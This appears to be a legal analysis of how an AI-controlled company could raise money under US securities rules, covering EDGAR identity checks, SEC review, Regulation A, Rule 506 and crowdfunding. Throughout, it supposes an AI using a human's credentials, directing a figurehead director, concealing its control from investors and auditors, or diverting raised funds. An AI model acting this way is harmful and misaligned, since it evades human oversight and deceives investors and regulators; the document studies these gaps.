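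People had to sign this document by hand until the SEC's *Electronic Signatures in Regulation S-T Rule 302* (2020) allowed electronic signatures. The conditions, which the law firm Perkins Coie sets out in *E-Signatures for SEC Filings*, are still written for human signers. The signer must present a credential, which the SEC's manual defines as something "exclusively possessed and controlled by an individual". Before first signing electronically, the signer must also sign a paper by hand, agreeing that electronic signatures are as binding as handwritten ones.

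If an AI signed with a human's credential, the signature would not meet this definition, because the human would no longer have exclusive control of the credential. But the SEC does not routinely see the authentication documents, so it might discover a breach only in an investigation.

### The identity check at EDGAR

Companies used to share a few EDGAR passwords and codes among their staff and advisers, which made it hard to tell who had submitted a filing. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) replaced this with logins for named individuals. New applicants had to use a revised application, Form ID, from 24 March 2025, and the individual logins became mandatory on 15 September. The old access codes permanently stopped working on 19 December 2025, according to the SEC's *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026).

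A new filer must name account administrators, the people who will manage its account. Most filers need at least two, but an individual needs only one, as does a company whose sole owner, director and officer are the same person. An AI-controlled company that sells shares to outside investors would not have a sole owner, so it would need a second named human. This could be someone at an outside filing agent, if the company provides a notarised power of attorney.

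The login proves little about a person's identity. Administrators sign in through Login.gov, a US government service, with an email address, a password and a second check such as a code sent to a phone. The SEC chose a level of service that does not require a passport or driving licence.

The stronger check is the notarised signature on Form ID. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume I)* (2025) requires it to come from an "authorized individual", meaning someone who can legally bind the applicant or holds a power of attorney from such a person. The notary may work online if a US state recognises the method, and foreign applicants may use a local equivalent. SEC staff then review the application separately from the offering itself and may ask for more documents. A false statement on the form can be a crime.

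Companies that already had accounts could move to the new system without a new notarised form, according to the SEC's guide to the change. The notary check therefore mainly affects newcomers. A seller with no person behind it would have nobody who could appear before a notary.

The new system lets software submit documents to the SEC through direct connections, but most filers that use them must name at least two technical administrators. To show who is filing, the program presents a token that an individual creates after logging in and that expires after 30 days. Some commenters asked for tokens that would represent a whole organisation or renew without human involvement. The SEC refused because it wanted to trace each filing to an individual and to limit the damage from a stolen token.

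An AI could therefore prepare and send filings under a human's token for up to 30 days, after which a human would have to log in again. The manual forbids people to share their login credentials "with other individuals". That wording does not mention software, but an AI that logged in with a human's credentials would defeat the SEC's stated purpose of identifying the individual who acts.

These checks also apply to Form 1-A for Regulation A offerings, Form C for crowdfunding and Form D, the notice for sales under Rules 504 and 506, because companies file all of them on EDGAR. Form D is normally due only after the first sale, so a private issuer may have investors' money before it reaches the identity check. A purely offshore sale under Regulation S requires no offering document on EDGAR.

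| Duty | What could perform it |
|---|---|
| Drafting the offering document | An AI |
| Checking the facts for due diligence | An AI could do much of the work, but the human signer must believe the result on reasonable grounds |
| Sending a filing to EDGAR | Software, using a token that a human created in the past 30 days |
| Logging in to EDGAR | A human, given the SEC's stated purpose |
| Signing the registration statement | A human, for themselves or on behalf of the company |
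| Signing the notarised Form ID | A human |
| Certifying reports under Sarbanes-Oxley | A human |

### The figurehead's signature

Suppose the $4 million company has one director, who is also its only officer and signs whatever the AI produces. The signature is valid, because section 6(a) requires signers to hold certain positions but not to make the company's decisions. The director could appear before the notary under their real name with genuine documents. The notary would confirm the director's identity and have no reason to ask whose instructions the director follows.

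A director who signs for an AI-controlled company can be liable for statements they cannot vouch for. If the prospectus is false, a director who simply signed what the AI provided has no better excuse than Auslander had. The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications are worse in one respect, because the director would have to certify that they reviewed each report and evaluated the controls behind it. If they did neither, the certification is false even if every number in the report is correct.

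The promise that a report is accurate "based on my knowledge" could be literally true even if the signer knows nothing. Ignorance might also help the director in a criminal case, because section 906 punishes only officers who knew that the report didn't meet the requirements. But deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, and prosecutors could easily make that argument against a director who agreed never to ask questions.

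Hiding the arrangement by presenting the director as the real chief executive would probably be enough on its own to make a prospectus misleading. McLean described material facts as those an investor needs to make an informed decision, and investors would very likely want to know that an AI ran the company. BarChris's prospectus listed its young in-house lawyer as an executive officer although he had no part in management, and McLean did not include this among its falsehoods. But investors are likely to care far more about who runs the company than about the role of a junior employee.

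A figurehead director can also avoid liability under Section 11 by resigning before the registration statement takes effect and telling both the company and the SEC in writing that he or she will not be responsible for it. The AI would then lose its only signer, and the SEC would have a written warning about the offering.

Investors can recover from the director only what the director has. If the claims come to $2.4 million and the director has $100,000, that covers about 4 percent. The rest would have to come from whatever the company has left, or from the auditors and any underwriters. These firms are gatekeepers, third parties that can stop an offering by refusing the cooperation it needs. Auditors are liable under section 11 for the accounts they certify, so they have a strong reason to find out who runs the company before they agree to be named in its prospectus.

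## How long does an offering take when the SEC must review it first?

Even after the right people have signed a registration statement, the company cannot sell securities until the statement takes effect. In recent IPOs, this has usually happened about four months or more after the first draft. The law requires a much shorter wait, but companies rarely insist on it. Regulation A offerings go through a similar review with a shorter document.

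### From first draft to first sale

The company usually starts by sending the SEC a draft registration statement that the public cannot see. SEC staff reply with a comment letter, which lists questions and requests for changes. The company answers and sends a new draft, and this continues until the staff have no more comments. The company must make its filing public at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings where managers present the company to investors. It then asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, sets a price and sells the shares.

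The law firm WilmerHale's *2026 IPO Report* (2026) covers US companies that raised at least $50 million in IPOs between 2022 and 2025. The median time from first submission to effectiveness was 115 days. A quarter of the companies took 85 days or less, and a quarter took 211 days or more. The SEC's first comment letter had a median of 22 comments, up from 16 in 2019–2021, and the median company amended its filing four times.

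Wilson Sonsini's *2025 Technology and Life Sciences IPO Report*, another law firm's survey, found longer waits among companies that went public in 2025, mostly in offerings above $75 million. The median wait was 4.9 months for technology companies and 6 months for life sciences companies, and even the fastest took 2.9 months. The typical company sent three confidential drafts. It started its roadshow 18 or 19 days after filing publicly, so the 15-day minimum accounts for little of the delay.

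An AI system could shorten the company's side of this exchange, but not the SEC's. In March 2026 the staff took about 30 days on average to send their first comments. If they took 30 days over the first draft and ten days over each of the next two, and an AI answered every letter the day it arrived, the company would still wait 50 days for the staff. The 15 days before the roadshow would bring the total to 65.

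The review also gives the staff a chance to ask who runs the company. A registration statement must describe the business experience of each director and executive officer over the past five years. If the only officer of a software company had never managed anything, the staff might well ask who makes the decisions. But the staff rely mainly on the document and the company's answers, so a figurehead director who lied consistently might go undetected.

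### The 20-day rule

Section 8(a) of the 1933 Act makes a registration statement effective automatically 20 days after filing. Issuers normally prevent this by adding a "delaying amendment", a notice on the cover that postpones effectiveness until the SEC declares it (law firm Davis Polk, 2025). This gives the staff time to finish their review. It also lets the SEC declare the statement effective less than 20 days after the last amendment, even though an amendment would otherwise restart the 20-day clock.

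Another reason to avoid the automatic route is that the issuer normally has to state a fixed price in the filing, and few companies want to choose a price almost three weeks before they sell.

The autumn 2025 government shutdown gave companies a reason to use the rule anyway. The shutdown began on 1 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025), and the SEC could no longer review filings or declare them effective as usual. MapLight Therapeutics, a Californian biotechnology company, filed on 6 October with a fixed price and no delaying amendment. Its registration statement took effect 20 days later, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025).

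On 9 October SEC staff made this easier by saying they would not recommend enforcement action against IPO issuers that left out the price and relied on automatic effectiveness during the shutdown, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). Wilson Sonsini lists six IPOs, including MapLight's, between 25 October and 5 November, while the government was shut. The other five presumably used the same route as MapLight.

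This is good evidence that the 20-day rule works, but weaker evidence that a company can skip the review. MapLight had published its filing on 19 September, before the shutdown, and probably had few staff comments left to answer. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Updates Guidance to Enable IPOs During Government Shutdown* advised companies with unresolved comments not to remove the delaying amendment.

Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the 43-day shutdown, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). When the staff returned, they did not require companies that had chosen the automatic route to restore the delaying amendment. Cooley's *Corp Fin Issues “Reopening” Guidance* notes that the usual liability for false statements still applied.

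Accounts in a registration statement can also become too old to use while a company waits. Axios' *Open SEC doesn't open IPO season* (2025) reported that accounts dated 30 June would go stale within a week of the reopening, so companies needed to add third-quarter figures. Software can produce new figures almost immediately, but such delays may also mean more work for the auditor.

The pricing objection mostly doesn't apply to a small company that sells unlisted shares at a fixed price. Such a company could file a complete registration statement without a delaying amendment and wait 20 days for it to take effect, even if the SEC's staff hadn't finished reading it. The SEC could prevent this mainly by issuing an order against the filing.

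### What a stop order can do

If a registration statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, section 8(b) lets the SEC block it before it takes effect. The SEC must give notice within ten days of the filing and offer the company a hearing. Under section 8(d), the SEC can also issue a stop order at any time if the statement appears to contain a material falsehood or omit a material fact. The SEC must again give notice and offer a hearing. A stop order suspends the statement's effectiveness, so the company can no longer lawfully sell under it.

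Section 8(e) could matter more to an AI-controlled company. When the SEC investigates whether to issue a stop order, this section lets it demand the company's records and question the company and its underwriters under oath. Refusing to cooperate is itself a ground for a stop order. An AI cannot give evidence under oath, so the SEC would presumably question the human director. If the director knew nothing about the business, the SEC would have a strong reason to investigate further.

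A stop order does not return money that investors have already paid. If the company sold all its shares within a few days of effectiveness, before any stop order, the buyers would have to sue to recover their money. The 20-day rule would therefore be a serious gap if a filing needed only the company's own statements, but a filing also needs the cooperation of outsiders.

### Auditors, lawyers, underwriters and exchanges

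A registered offering can involve four kinds of gatekeeper. The law requires an auditor and a lawyer, and most IPO investors also expect an underwriter and a stock exchange, though the law requires neither.

The auditor must be independent of the company and registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Along with invoices and bank records, auditing standards require a letter in which management takes responsibility for the accounts and confirms that it has disclosed any fraud it knows of. The chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign it. An auditor who discovered that these officers knew nothing about the business would have good reason to withdraw.

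The company must publicly file its lawyer's written opinion that the securities will be legally issued. This opinion is routine for an ordinary Delaware corporation with a human board, even if the directors follow an AI's instructions. It would be much harder to give for a memberless LLC or LoPucki's boardless corporation, because no court has clearly upheld either.

Underwriters have reasons to investigate a company, since they are liable under section 11 and their reputation depends on the companies whose shares they sell. WilmerHale puts the median underwriting fee at 7 percent of the proceeds. On a $4 million offering that is $280,000, which might not be enough to interest a well-known bank.

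WilmerHale also says that IPO investors "invest in people" and that candidates should generally have at least $75 million in annual revenue. But the same survey suggests that the market is less demanding, since the median company that went public in 2025 had revenue of $18.7 million and raised $14.3 million. The median company that raised less than $50 million ended the year 59 percent below its offering price, which may make investors more cautious about small, unusual issuers.

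The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, although new companies get time to comply. A director who obeyed the AI running the company would not be independent in any useful sense. But a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, can opt out of the majority requirement, so an AI that controlled most of the votes through another company might avoid it. The company would still need an audit committee of independent directors. They oversee the auditor and would be well placed to notice that the executives were not making the decisions.

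### Regulation A

Under Regulation A, a company files an offering statement on Form 1-A, and SEC staff must "qualify" it before any sale. Alois (2026), in *Reg A And Reg CF*, notes that very few issuers used Regulation A before the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for small companies to raise money. The limit later rose from $50 million to $75 million. A smaller tier has a lower limit and different conditions:

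| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most a company can raise in 12 months | $20 million | $75 million |
| Audited accounts | Generally not necessary | Necessary |
| Limit for investors who are not accredited | None | For individuals, 10 percent of annual income or net worth, whichever is greater, unless the shares will trade on an exchange |
| State review | In each state where the company sells | None |
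| Later reports to the SEC | A report when the offering ends | Annual and half-yearly reports, and notices of major events |

The issuer, its senior officers and a majority of its board must sign Form 1-A, as they would a registration statement. Section 11 does not apply, because Form 1-A is not a registration statement, but investors can still sue the seller over false statements under another section of the Act.

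A Regulation A offering statement takes effect only when the SEC issues an order qualifying it. No 20-day rule applies, so an issuer could not get around the shutdown the way MapLight did. A company that starts with a confidential draft must also make its filing public at least 21 days before qualification. SEC comments and the company's amendments usually take a few months.

The cost varies by issuer. The SEC charges no filing fee, but most companies pay lawyers, and a Tier 2 company also pays an auditor. Many pay a broker or online platform to find investors. If these fees totaled $300,000, they would use up 7.5 percent of a $4 million offering, far less than the cost of a full IPO.

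Two of Regulation A's eligibility conditions could cause trouble for an AI-controlled company, apart from the rules that exclude issuers connected to people with certain past misconduct. The regulation excludes early-stage companies without a specific business plan. It also requires the issuer to be organised, and to have its principal place of business, in the United States or Canada.

SEC staff interpret the principal place of business as the place from which the officers, partners or managers primarily direct the company. This assumes that the people with those titles make the decisions. If a director in Ohio carries out the instructions of an AI on servers in Iceland, the company's principal place of business is arguably Ohio, because the AI holds no office. But the SEC could reply that nobody in Ohio directs the company.

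In 2019 the SEC sued Longfin, a financial technology company, and its chief executive, alleging that they had obtained qualification for a Regulation A offering by falsely stating that the company was managed principally in the United States. Longfin had listed on Nasdaq in December 2017, after the offering. The SEC also alleged that about 90 percent of the company's 2017 revenue was fictitious.

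As Longfin shows, a review of documents may reveal little about who runs a company and from where. SEC staff had qualified Longfin's offering, and Nasdaq had accepted its listing. Several other early Regulation A companies that listed on exchanges also performed badly, and in 2019 Nasdaq began requiring companies that list through Regulation A to have at least two years of operating history. A newly formed AI-run company would not meet that requirement, though it could still sell unlisted shares.

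Companies have also raised fairly little money under Regulation A. SEC staff counted about $2.4 billion between mid-2015 and the end of 2019, nearly all of it under Tier 2. Alois describes growth in the use of Regulation A and crowdfunding as "choppy". Once the SEC qualifies an offering, the company may sell the securities, but it still has to find buyers. The SEC nevertheless used Regulation A as a model for part of its 2026 token proposal.

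### State regulators and the May 2026 proposals

Each US state has its own securities law, often called a "blue sky" law. Federal law overrides state registration requirements for SEC-registered securities that trade on a national exchange, but not yet for unlisted ones. A company that registers unlisted shares with the SEC must also register them in each state where it sells them, according to the law firm Proskauer.

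Some state regulators check more than disclosure and can refuse an offering they consider unfair or too risky, as Massachusetts did with Apple's IPO in 1980. A company that disclosed its AI management could therefore satisfy the SEC and still have a state reject its unlisted or Tier 1 offering.

The SEC's *Registered Offering Reform*, proposed on 19 May 2026, would remove this obstacle by pre-empting state registration requirements for all registered offerings, whether or not the securities are listed. States could still prosecute fraud. The change would not help Tier 1 issuers, whose offerings are exempt from SEC registration.

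Most of the other proposals would help only companies that already report to the SEC:

- More companies could use Form S-3, a short registration statement that relies on reports the company has already filed. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, explain that a company could use it immediately after going public instead of waiting a year. It would no longer need $75 million of shares in public hands to sell an unlimited amount.
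- Exchange-listed companies that qualify for Form S-3 and have reported for at least 12 months could file statements that take effect automatically, without prior review. Only the largest issuers can do this now.
- Smaller companies would face lighter reporting duties. According to RegAlert (2026), many would no longer need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls, and the smallest would get 30 more days to file annual reports.

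The SEC would also reverse the default behind the 20-day rule. Juarez and colleagues explain that every registration statement would wait for the SEC to act unless the issuer added a notice choosing to have it take effect automatically after 20 days. This would prevent filings from taking effect by accident.

These changes would not make a first registered offering much faster, but they could have a larger effect on later offerings. Proskauer points out that the staff would be able to review fewer registration statements before sales began. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) describes a programme of reviewing each reporting company's annual report at least once every three years, so a company might raise money several times between reviews. An AI that gained control of an already public company might benefit more from these changes than one that started a new company.

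The proposals would offer some protection against this by barring shell companies, issuers of very cheap "penny stocks" and companies with certain recent securities violations from using the short form. These exclusions depend on what the company is and has done, so they would not necessarily cover a real business whose management had passed to an AI.

The SEC (2026) accepted comments on its proposals until 27 July. It does not appear to have adopted them by the end of October, when opponents were still urging it to withdraw them.

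### Applying both routes to the $4 million company

The company that wants $4 million within two months could not rely on an ordinary IPO. The fastest company in Wilson Sonsini's survey took 2.9 months. Even the lowest legal, accounting and printing costs in that survey, plus a 7 percent underwriting fee, would total about $1.35 million, about a third of the $4 million, although the survey covers much larger offerings.

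The 20-day route could in theory meet the deadline. If the company already had audited accounts and sold unlisted shares without an underwriter, it would have about 40 days for preparation and sales. It would also have to satisfy the regulator in every state where it sold shares, and it would risk a stop order if it ignored the SEC staff's questions.

Tier 2 of Regulation A avoids state review, but its investor limits would slow the sale. Someone with an income of $80,000 and a net worth of $50,000 could invest at most $8,000. To raise $4 million, the company would need 500 such people to invest the maximum, or 4,000 people to invest $1,000 each. An AI could answer questions from 4,000 investors more cheaply than a human team could, so the limits might burden an AI-controlled company less than other issuers. The company would probably still miss the deadline because the review takes months.

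With accountable founders, the company could complete either kind of offering if it could wait for the review. In the no-person case it could complete neither, because it would have no officers to sign the filing or be described in it, and no managers to give an auditor the required letter. A figurehead director could fill these roles. Tier 1 might then be the easiest route to qualify for, because it generally requires no audit, and an auditor is the outsider most likely to examine how the company really works. State examiners would be the main remaining check, and they would see largely the same documents as the SEC.

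## What does a private placement require when no regulator reviews it?

A company can avoid both SEC review and state examiners by selling its securities in a private placement. It chooses its buyers, usually wealthy people and investment funds, and may take their money before it files anything, with no legally required waiting period.

Private placements rely on section 4(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which exempts sales by an issuer that do not involve a public offering. The Act doesn't define a public offering, so the Supreme Court had to in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, an animal feed company, had sold shares to employees, including a stenographer and a bakeshop foreman. The Court held that an offering is private if the people offered the shares can "fend for themselves" without the Act's protection, and the company had not shown that these employees could. The SEC's later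 rules on private placements follow the same idea. Most of their conditions concern the buyers, and very few concern the people who run the company.

### The two versions of Rule 506

The "fend for themselves" standard is vague, so most issuers rely on Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which sets clearer conditions. The rule has two versions, and neither limits how much a company can raise.

Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise or use any other "general solicitation". It can sell to any number of accredited investors, but to no more than 35 non-accredited investors in any 90-day period. Each non-accredited investor must be able to judge the investment's risks, alone or with an adviser's help. The company must also give them a disclosure document with financial statements, similar to what Regulation A requires, as the SEC explains in its token proposal. It need not give accredited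 investors any particular information.

Rule 506(c), which the SEC adopted in 2013 under the JOBS Act, lets a company advertise an offering to anyone, but every buyer must be accredited, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this.

Some conditions apply to both versions. Certain past misconduct by people connected to the offering disqualifies the issuer. States cannot require registration, but they can ask for a notice and a fee. Buyers receive "restricted securities", which they generally must hold for a year before reselling to the public, or six months if the company already reports to the SEC.

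The ban on general solicitation would probably hinder an AI more than a human founder. SEC staff accept that a company has not solicited generally if it had a substantive relationship with the investor before the offering began. A founder may have such relationships with former colleagues and past backers. An AI that emails a hundred strangers would break Rule 506(b) with its first message, and the buyers could demand their money back. The same emails would be lawful under Rule 506(c), which allows general solicitation.

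An AI could also pay someone who already knows investors. But anyone who finds investors for a commission may have to register as a broker. The SEC rule that protects a company's own staff from this requirement covers only natural persons. An AI that belongs to the company probably doesn't need that protection, because a company that sells its own shares is not a broker. A vendor that rents out a fundraising AI for a percentage of the money raised might well be a broker.

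### How much companies raise privately

The SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business Capital* for fiscal year 2025 compares what companies raised by each route, excluding investment funds:

| Route | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c) | $24 billion |
| Regulation A | $1.2 billion |
| Rule 504 | $300 million |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $235 million |
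| Offshore sales and resales to large institutions (Regulation S and Rule 144A) | $1 trillion |
| IPOs | $47 billion |
| Other registered offerings | $1.4 trillion |

Companies thus raised about eight and a half times as much under Rule 506 as in IPOs. Large companies that are already public account for most of the $1.4 trillion in other registered offerings, so Rule 506 is the usual route for a young company. *SEC’s Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business*, a summary of the same report, notes that most operating companies using Regulation D in the past three years were less than three years old, so a newly formed company run by an AI would not stand out by its age.

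Totals that include funds are much larger. In 2025 issuers raised $2.4 trillion through 34,553 offerings under Regulation D, while 374 IPOs raised just over $70 billion, according to SEC figures that beSpacific reproduced. Most of the $2.4 trillion went to pooled funds, which invest on behalf of others.

All of these private totals are uncertain. Issuers do not have to report the final amount they raised, as Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Shares Exempt Offering Numbers* points out. Some private sales also rely directly on section 4(a)(2) and never appear in the Regulation D data. Investment banks tend to prefer section 4(a)(2) to Rule 506(b), according to freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business Capital* (2026), a commentary on the SEC report.

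### Form D

Form D, an electronic notice (SEC, 2025), is due 15 days after the first sale. The date of first sale is the day the first investor becomes irrevocably committed to invest.

The form is short and contains no financial statements, and the company can decline to state its revenue. It gives its name, address, legal form and place of incorporation. It states which exemption it is using, how much it hopes to raise, how much it has sold, and how many investors have bought. It also reports any sales commissions and any proceeds that will go to its own managers.

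Form D must also name the company's "related persons", which means its executive officers, directors and promoters. A promoter is someone who took the initiative in founding the business. In the figurehead case, the only name might be the director's. The form has no question about who instructs the directors or who owns the company. In 2008 the SEC dropped a question about who owned 10 percent or more of the shares.

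Someone with authority to act for the company signs Form D. The signature carries much less risk than one on a registration statement, because section 11 does not apply to Form D. By signing, the company also appoints the SEC and state regulators to receive legal papers on its behalf. An investor could then start a lawsuit even if nobody answered at the company's address, but might still be unable to collect any money.

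A company does not lose the Rule 506 exemption just because it fails to file Form D, since filing is not a condition of the exemption. It loses the right to use Regulation D in future only if a court has issued an order against it for failing to file. The SEC sometimes fines companies that don't file, as it did three firms in December 2024.

SEC economists estimated in 2013 that issuers did not file a Form D for as many as 10 percent of eligible offerings. They based the estimate on funds with registered advisers and offerings handled by registered brokers. Such advisers and brokers usually have compliance staff, so the share could well be higher among startups without either.

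An AI-controlled company that never filed Form D would be breaking a rule, but its sale could still be exempt from registration, and its buyers could not cancel their purchases because of the missing form. The company would also avoid EDGAR's identity checks. Form D is therefore a weak barrier, although its absence might deter a careful investor who looked for it.

### Who counts as an accredited investor

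A human being can qualify as an accredited investor in several ways:

- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, excluding the main home
- an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year
- one of three professional licences for selling securities or advising on them
- being a director or executive officer of the company that is selling the securities

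The last test is based on the assumption that a company's managers know its business. The director of an AI-controlled company would count as an accredited investor in that company's shares even if the director knew nothing about its business.

The SEC's small business staff report that 13 percent of the US population qualifies as accredited investors. About 10 percent qualify through household net worth, 3 percent through personal income, 3 percent through household income and 2 percent through expertise, and some people pass more than one test. An earlier SEC staff review counted households instead and found that 24.3 million, or about 18.5 percent, qualified in 2022.

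The dollar thresholds for accredited investors have hardly changed since the early 1980s, so inflation has greatly increased the number of people who qualify. In 2019, a lawyers' association that represents investors and wanted the definition updated told the SEC that 8.9 percent of households passed the income test, compared with 0.5 percent in 1983, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC asks about changing accredited investor rule comments pour in* (2019). The original rule would have treated many of today's accredited investors as needing protection, and an AI-controlled company could lawfully approach them without disclosing any specific information.

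### How an issuer verifies its buyers

Under Rule 506(b), the company needs only a reasonable belief that a buyer is accredited, and a questionnaire is often enough. Rule 506(c) requires more, and it lists some methods the SEC accepts for individual buyers, such as checking two years of tax forms, or bank statements together with a credit report. A company can also rely on a letter from the buyer's lawyer, accountant, broker or investment adviser.

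Investors often dislike handing over such documents, which may partly explain why companies raised sixteen times as much under Rule 506(b). On 12 March 2025 the SEC's staff made verification easier. freewritings.law's *Regulation D* describes their guidance as a restatement of existing principles. In a letter to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the staff agreed that a high minimum investment can be enough, together with these conditions:

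- An individual invests at least $200,000, or a company at least $1 million.
- The buyer states in writing that it is accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum investment.
- The issuer has no actual knowledge that either statement is false.

For a company that qualifies only because all its owners are accredited, the minimum can depend on the number of owners.

An AI could easily administer this process, since it involves a signed statement and a bank transfer. The "actual knowledge" condition is harder to apply. Suppose a buyer tells the company's AI in a chat that a cousin is lending the money, and no human reads the message. A court might treat the company as knowing this, because it chose to have software read its messages. But courts normally attribute to a company what its human staff know, and it isn't clear what they would do if only a program had received the information.

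The letter gives the staff's view and does not bind a court. It also does nothing to verify the seller. A $200,000 payment is good evidence of the buyer's wealth, but the buyer may learn nothing about who controls the company.

### Proposals to admit more buyers

On 30 September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on two further ways to become accredited. One is an exam that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would develop, and the other is a set of professional credentials. According to the SEC (2026), these credentials include a certified public accountant's licence, the Chartered Financial Analyst and Certified Financial Planner qualifications, and FINRA's licences for investment bankers and research analysts.

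Hunter (2026) reported in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* that the exam would cost about $100 and consist of roughly 75 multiple-choice questions over two hours. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it, and a pass would last ten years.

Supporters of an exam argue that wealth is a poor measure of understanding. At an SEC forum in March 2026, several panellists said the current thresholds exclude too many people in regions where incomes and living costs are lower. An exam measures understanding of the subjects it covers, but someone could pass it and then lose all their savings on one startup.

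ThinkAdvisor's article quotes a different objection from 2019. One commenter argued that companies turned down by banks and sophisticated investors should not be able to solicit unsophisticated people instead. If venture funds refused to invest in an AI-controlled company because no human was in charge, people who had passed the exam would be an obvious group for the company to approach next. They might know how to read a balance sheet but not think to ask who makes the company's decisions.

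The SEC was still considering the exam and accepting comments on November 30, according to *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026).

The U.S. Congress has considered similar changes. The INVEST Act, a package of capital markets bills that would also alter the accredited investor definition, passed the House in December 2025. It was still before Congress at the time of the March forum, according to the SEC's *45th Annual Report on the Forum* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. In July, Almazora (2026) reported in *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* that a separate House bill would let investors qualify by taking advice from a registered adviser or broker.

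The SEC may also overhaul the exemptions more widely, but it does not appear to have proposed doing so by early December. *Back to School Edition* (Lynn, 2026) listed four proposals that the SEC's agenda had scheduled for October 2026. One is this overhaul, which would update the exempt offering routes, perhaps by raising their limits or creating new exemptions. Another would clarify when people who find investors must register as brokers, and a third would make restricted securities easier to resell. The fourth, on giving ordinary investors more access to private markets, seems to correspond to the September package.

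The changes to the accredited investor definition would let more people buy without the protection of a registered offering, which would make the buyers' own judgement more important. None of the changes would add a test for the issuer's management.

### An AI-controlled company as the buyer

Companies can be accredited investors too. A corporation, partnership or LLC generally qualifies if it has total assets above $5 million and was not formed specifically to buy the securities on offer. The SEC proposed including LLCs and adding a test for other entities based on the investments they own (Federal Register, 2020). It adopted both changes in August 2020, setting the threshold for the new test at $5 million of investments.

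These tests do not depend on who manages the company. An AI-controlled LLC with $6 million in the bank from selling software would qualify as a buyer. A company with no human managers could also qualify, if state law allowed it to exist.

Trusts face a stricter rule than LLCs. A trust with more than $5 million qualifies under the equivalent test only if a sophisticated "person" directs the purchase. An AI is not a person under the 1933 Act, so a trust whose investments an AI chose might fail the test, while an LLC with the same assets and AI would pass. The SEC probably did not intend this difference, since it wrote the condition long before software could plausibly direct a trust.

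One AI-controlled company could therefore lawfully fund another. This would not bring in outside money, because an AI would already control the funds. The greater risk is to human investors who join the same offering. Small investors often rely on a lead investor to examine the company and negotiate the terms. If the same AI controlled both the company and the lead investor, the lead investor's approval would be worthless as evidence. An honest issuer would have to disclose this connection, because investors would clearly want to know.

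### Raising the $4 million privately

Of the routes so far, Rule 506 best fits the company seeking $4 million. The law would let it raise the whole amount in a day. If it used the staff's high-minimum method, it would need 20 individuals to invest $200,000 each, or four companies to invest $1 million each.

Finding those buyers would be the hard part. According to the SEC's small business staff, 445,535 active angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, invested $17.9 billion in 2024. That is an average of about $40,000 each, a fifth of the minimum. The average business that received angel money got about $323,000. The company could accept smaller amounts and verify its buyers by other methods, but it would then need more buyers. It might do better to look for one or two venture funds.

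According to the same staff report, founders raising a seed round (an early investment round) of $3 million to $4 million may have to contact more than 200 investors and hold over 60 first meetings and 20 to 30 follow-up meetings. Five to seven investors may then investigate the company in detail, resulting in one or two serious offers.

An AI could contact 20,000 investors as easily as 200 and prepare for every meeting, but it could not speed up the investors' own decisions. Speakers at the SEC's March forum said personal rapport was critical to raising early money. A two-month raise is possible if a fund moves quickly, but the law doesn't require it to.

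A company with accountable founders could use either version of Rule 506, and the founders could attend meetings with investors. A company with a figurehead director could meet the legal conditions nearly as easily. The director would sign Form D and the investor contracts, and no auditor or regulator would have to examine the arrangement before the sale. But an investor who spent an hour asking the director about the product, the customers and the plans for the money would probably notice that the director had no answers of their own.

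In the no-person case, there is still no legal person to issue securities. Rule 506 adds few other obstacles. Unlike the crowdfunding exemption, it does not require a US company, and it does not require human managers. A memberless LLC that sold notes to accredited investors might meet every condition of the exemption without a human acting for it, and need one only after the sale, for Form D.

Private investors therefore have to protect themselves before they invest, because by the time they rely on the rules against fraud, they have usually lost the money. They can ask for audited accounts, check the managers' backgrounds, speak to customers, and require a lawyer's opinion that the company validly issued its shares. A large investor can also demand a seat on the board. An AI-controlled company that wanted their money would have to accept these terms or look for less careful investors.

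Even wealthy investors do not always take such precautions. The SEC alleged in 2018 that Theranos, a private blood-testing company, had raised more than $700 million through false or exaggerated claims about its technology and finances. Investors could easily have found out who ran Theranos, which had a famous founder and a distinguished board, but that did not protect them. Competition to invest in AI companies could make buyers similarly careless.

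Investors can limit their losses by paying in stages, with each payment depending on the company's progress. Speakers at the March forum noted that this is becoming more common. If the company raising $4 million received $500,000 at first and the rest only after it had delivered a working product to named customers, an AI that wanted the money for something else could take at most an eighth of it before anyone checked.

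## How do crowdfunding limits and portals restrict an issuer?

Crowdfunding suits a company that cannot find 20 wealthy investors but might find a few thousand ordinary ones. Regulation Crowdfunding, which the SEC adopted in 2015 under the JOBS Act, lets a company sell securities online to anyone without the SEC's prior approval. Instead, the rules limit how much each company can raise and how much each person can invest. They also require the company to sell through an intermediary, which must reject some companies.

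### The cap on the company

eCFR's *Regulation Crowdfunding, General Rules and Regulations* (2026) lets a company sell up to $5 million of securities in any 12 months under the crowdfunding exemption. The cap covers the company and any entities it controls or that are under common control with it. The definition of control does not require the controller to be a person. If one AI ran five companies, they would arguably share a single $5 million cap, even if each had its own human director. But enforcing the shared cap would require knowing that the same AI ran all five.

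### The limit on each investor

Accredited investors may invest any amount. Everyone else has a 12-month limit, which covers their crowdfunding purchases from all companies together:

- If either their income or their net worth is below $124,000, the limit is 5 percent of whichever is greater, or $2,500 if that is more.
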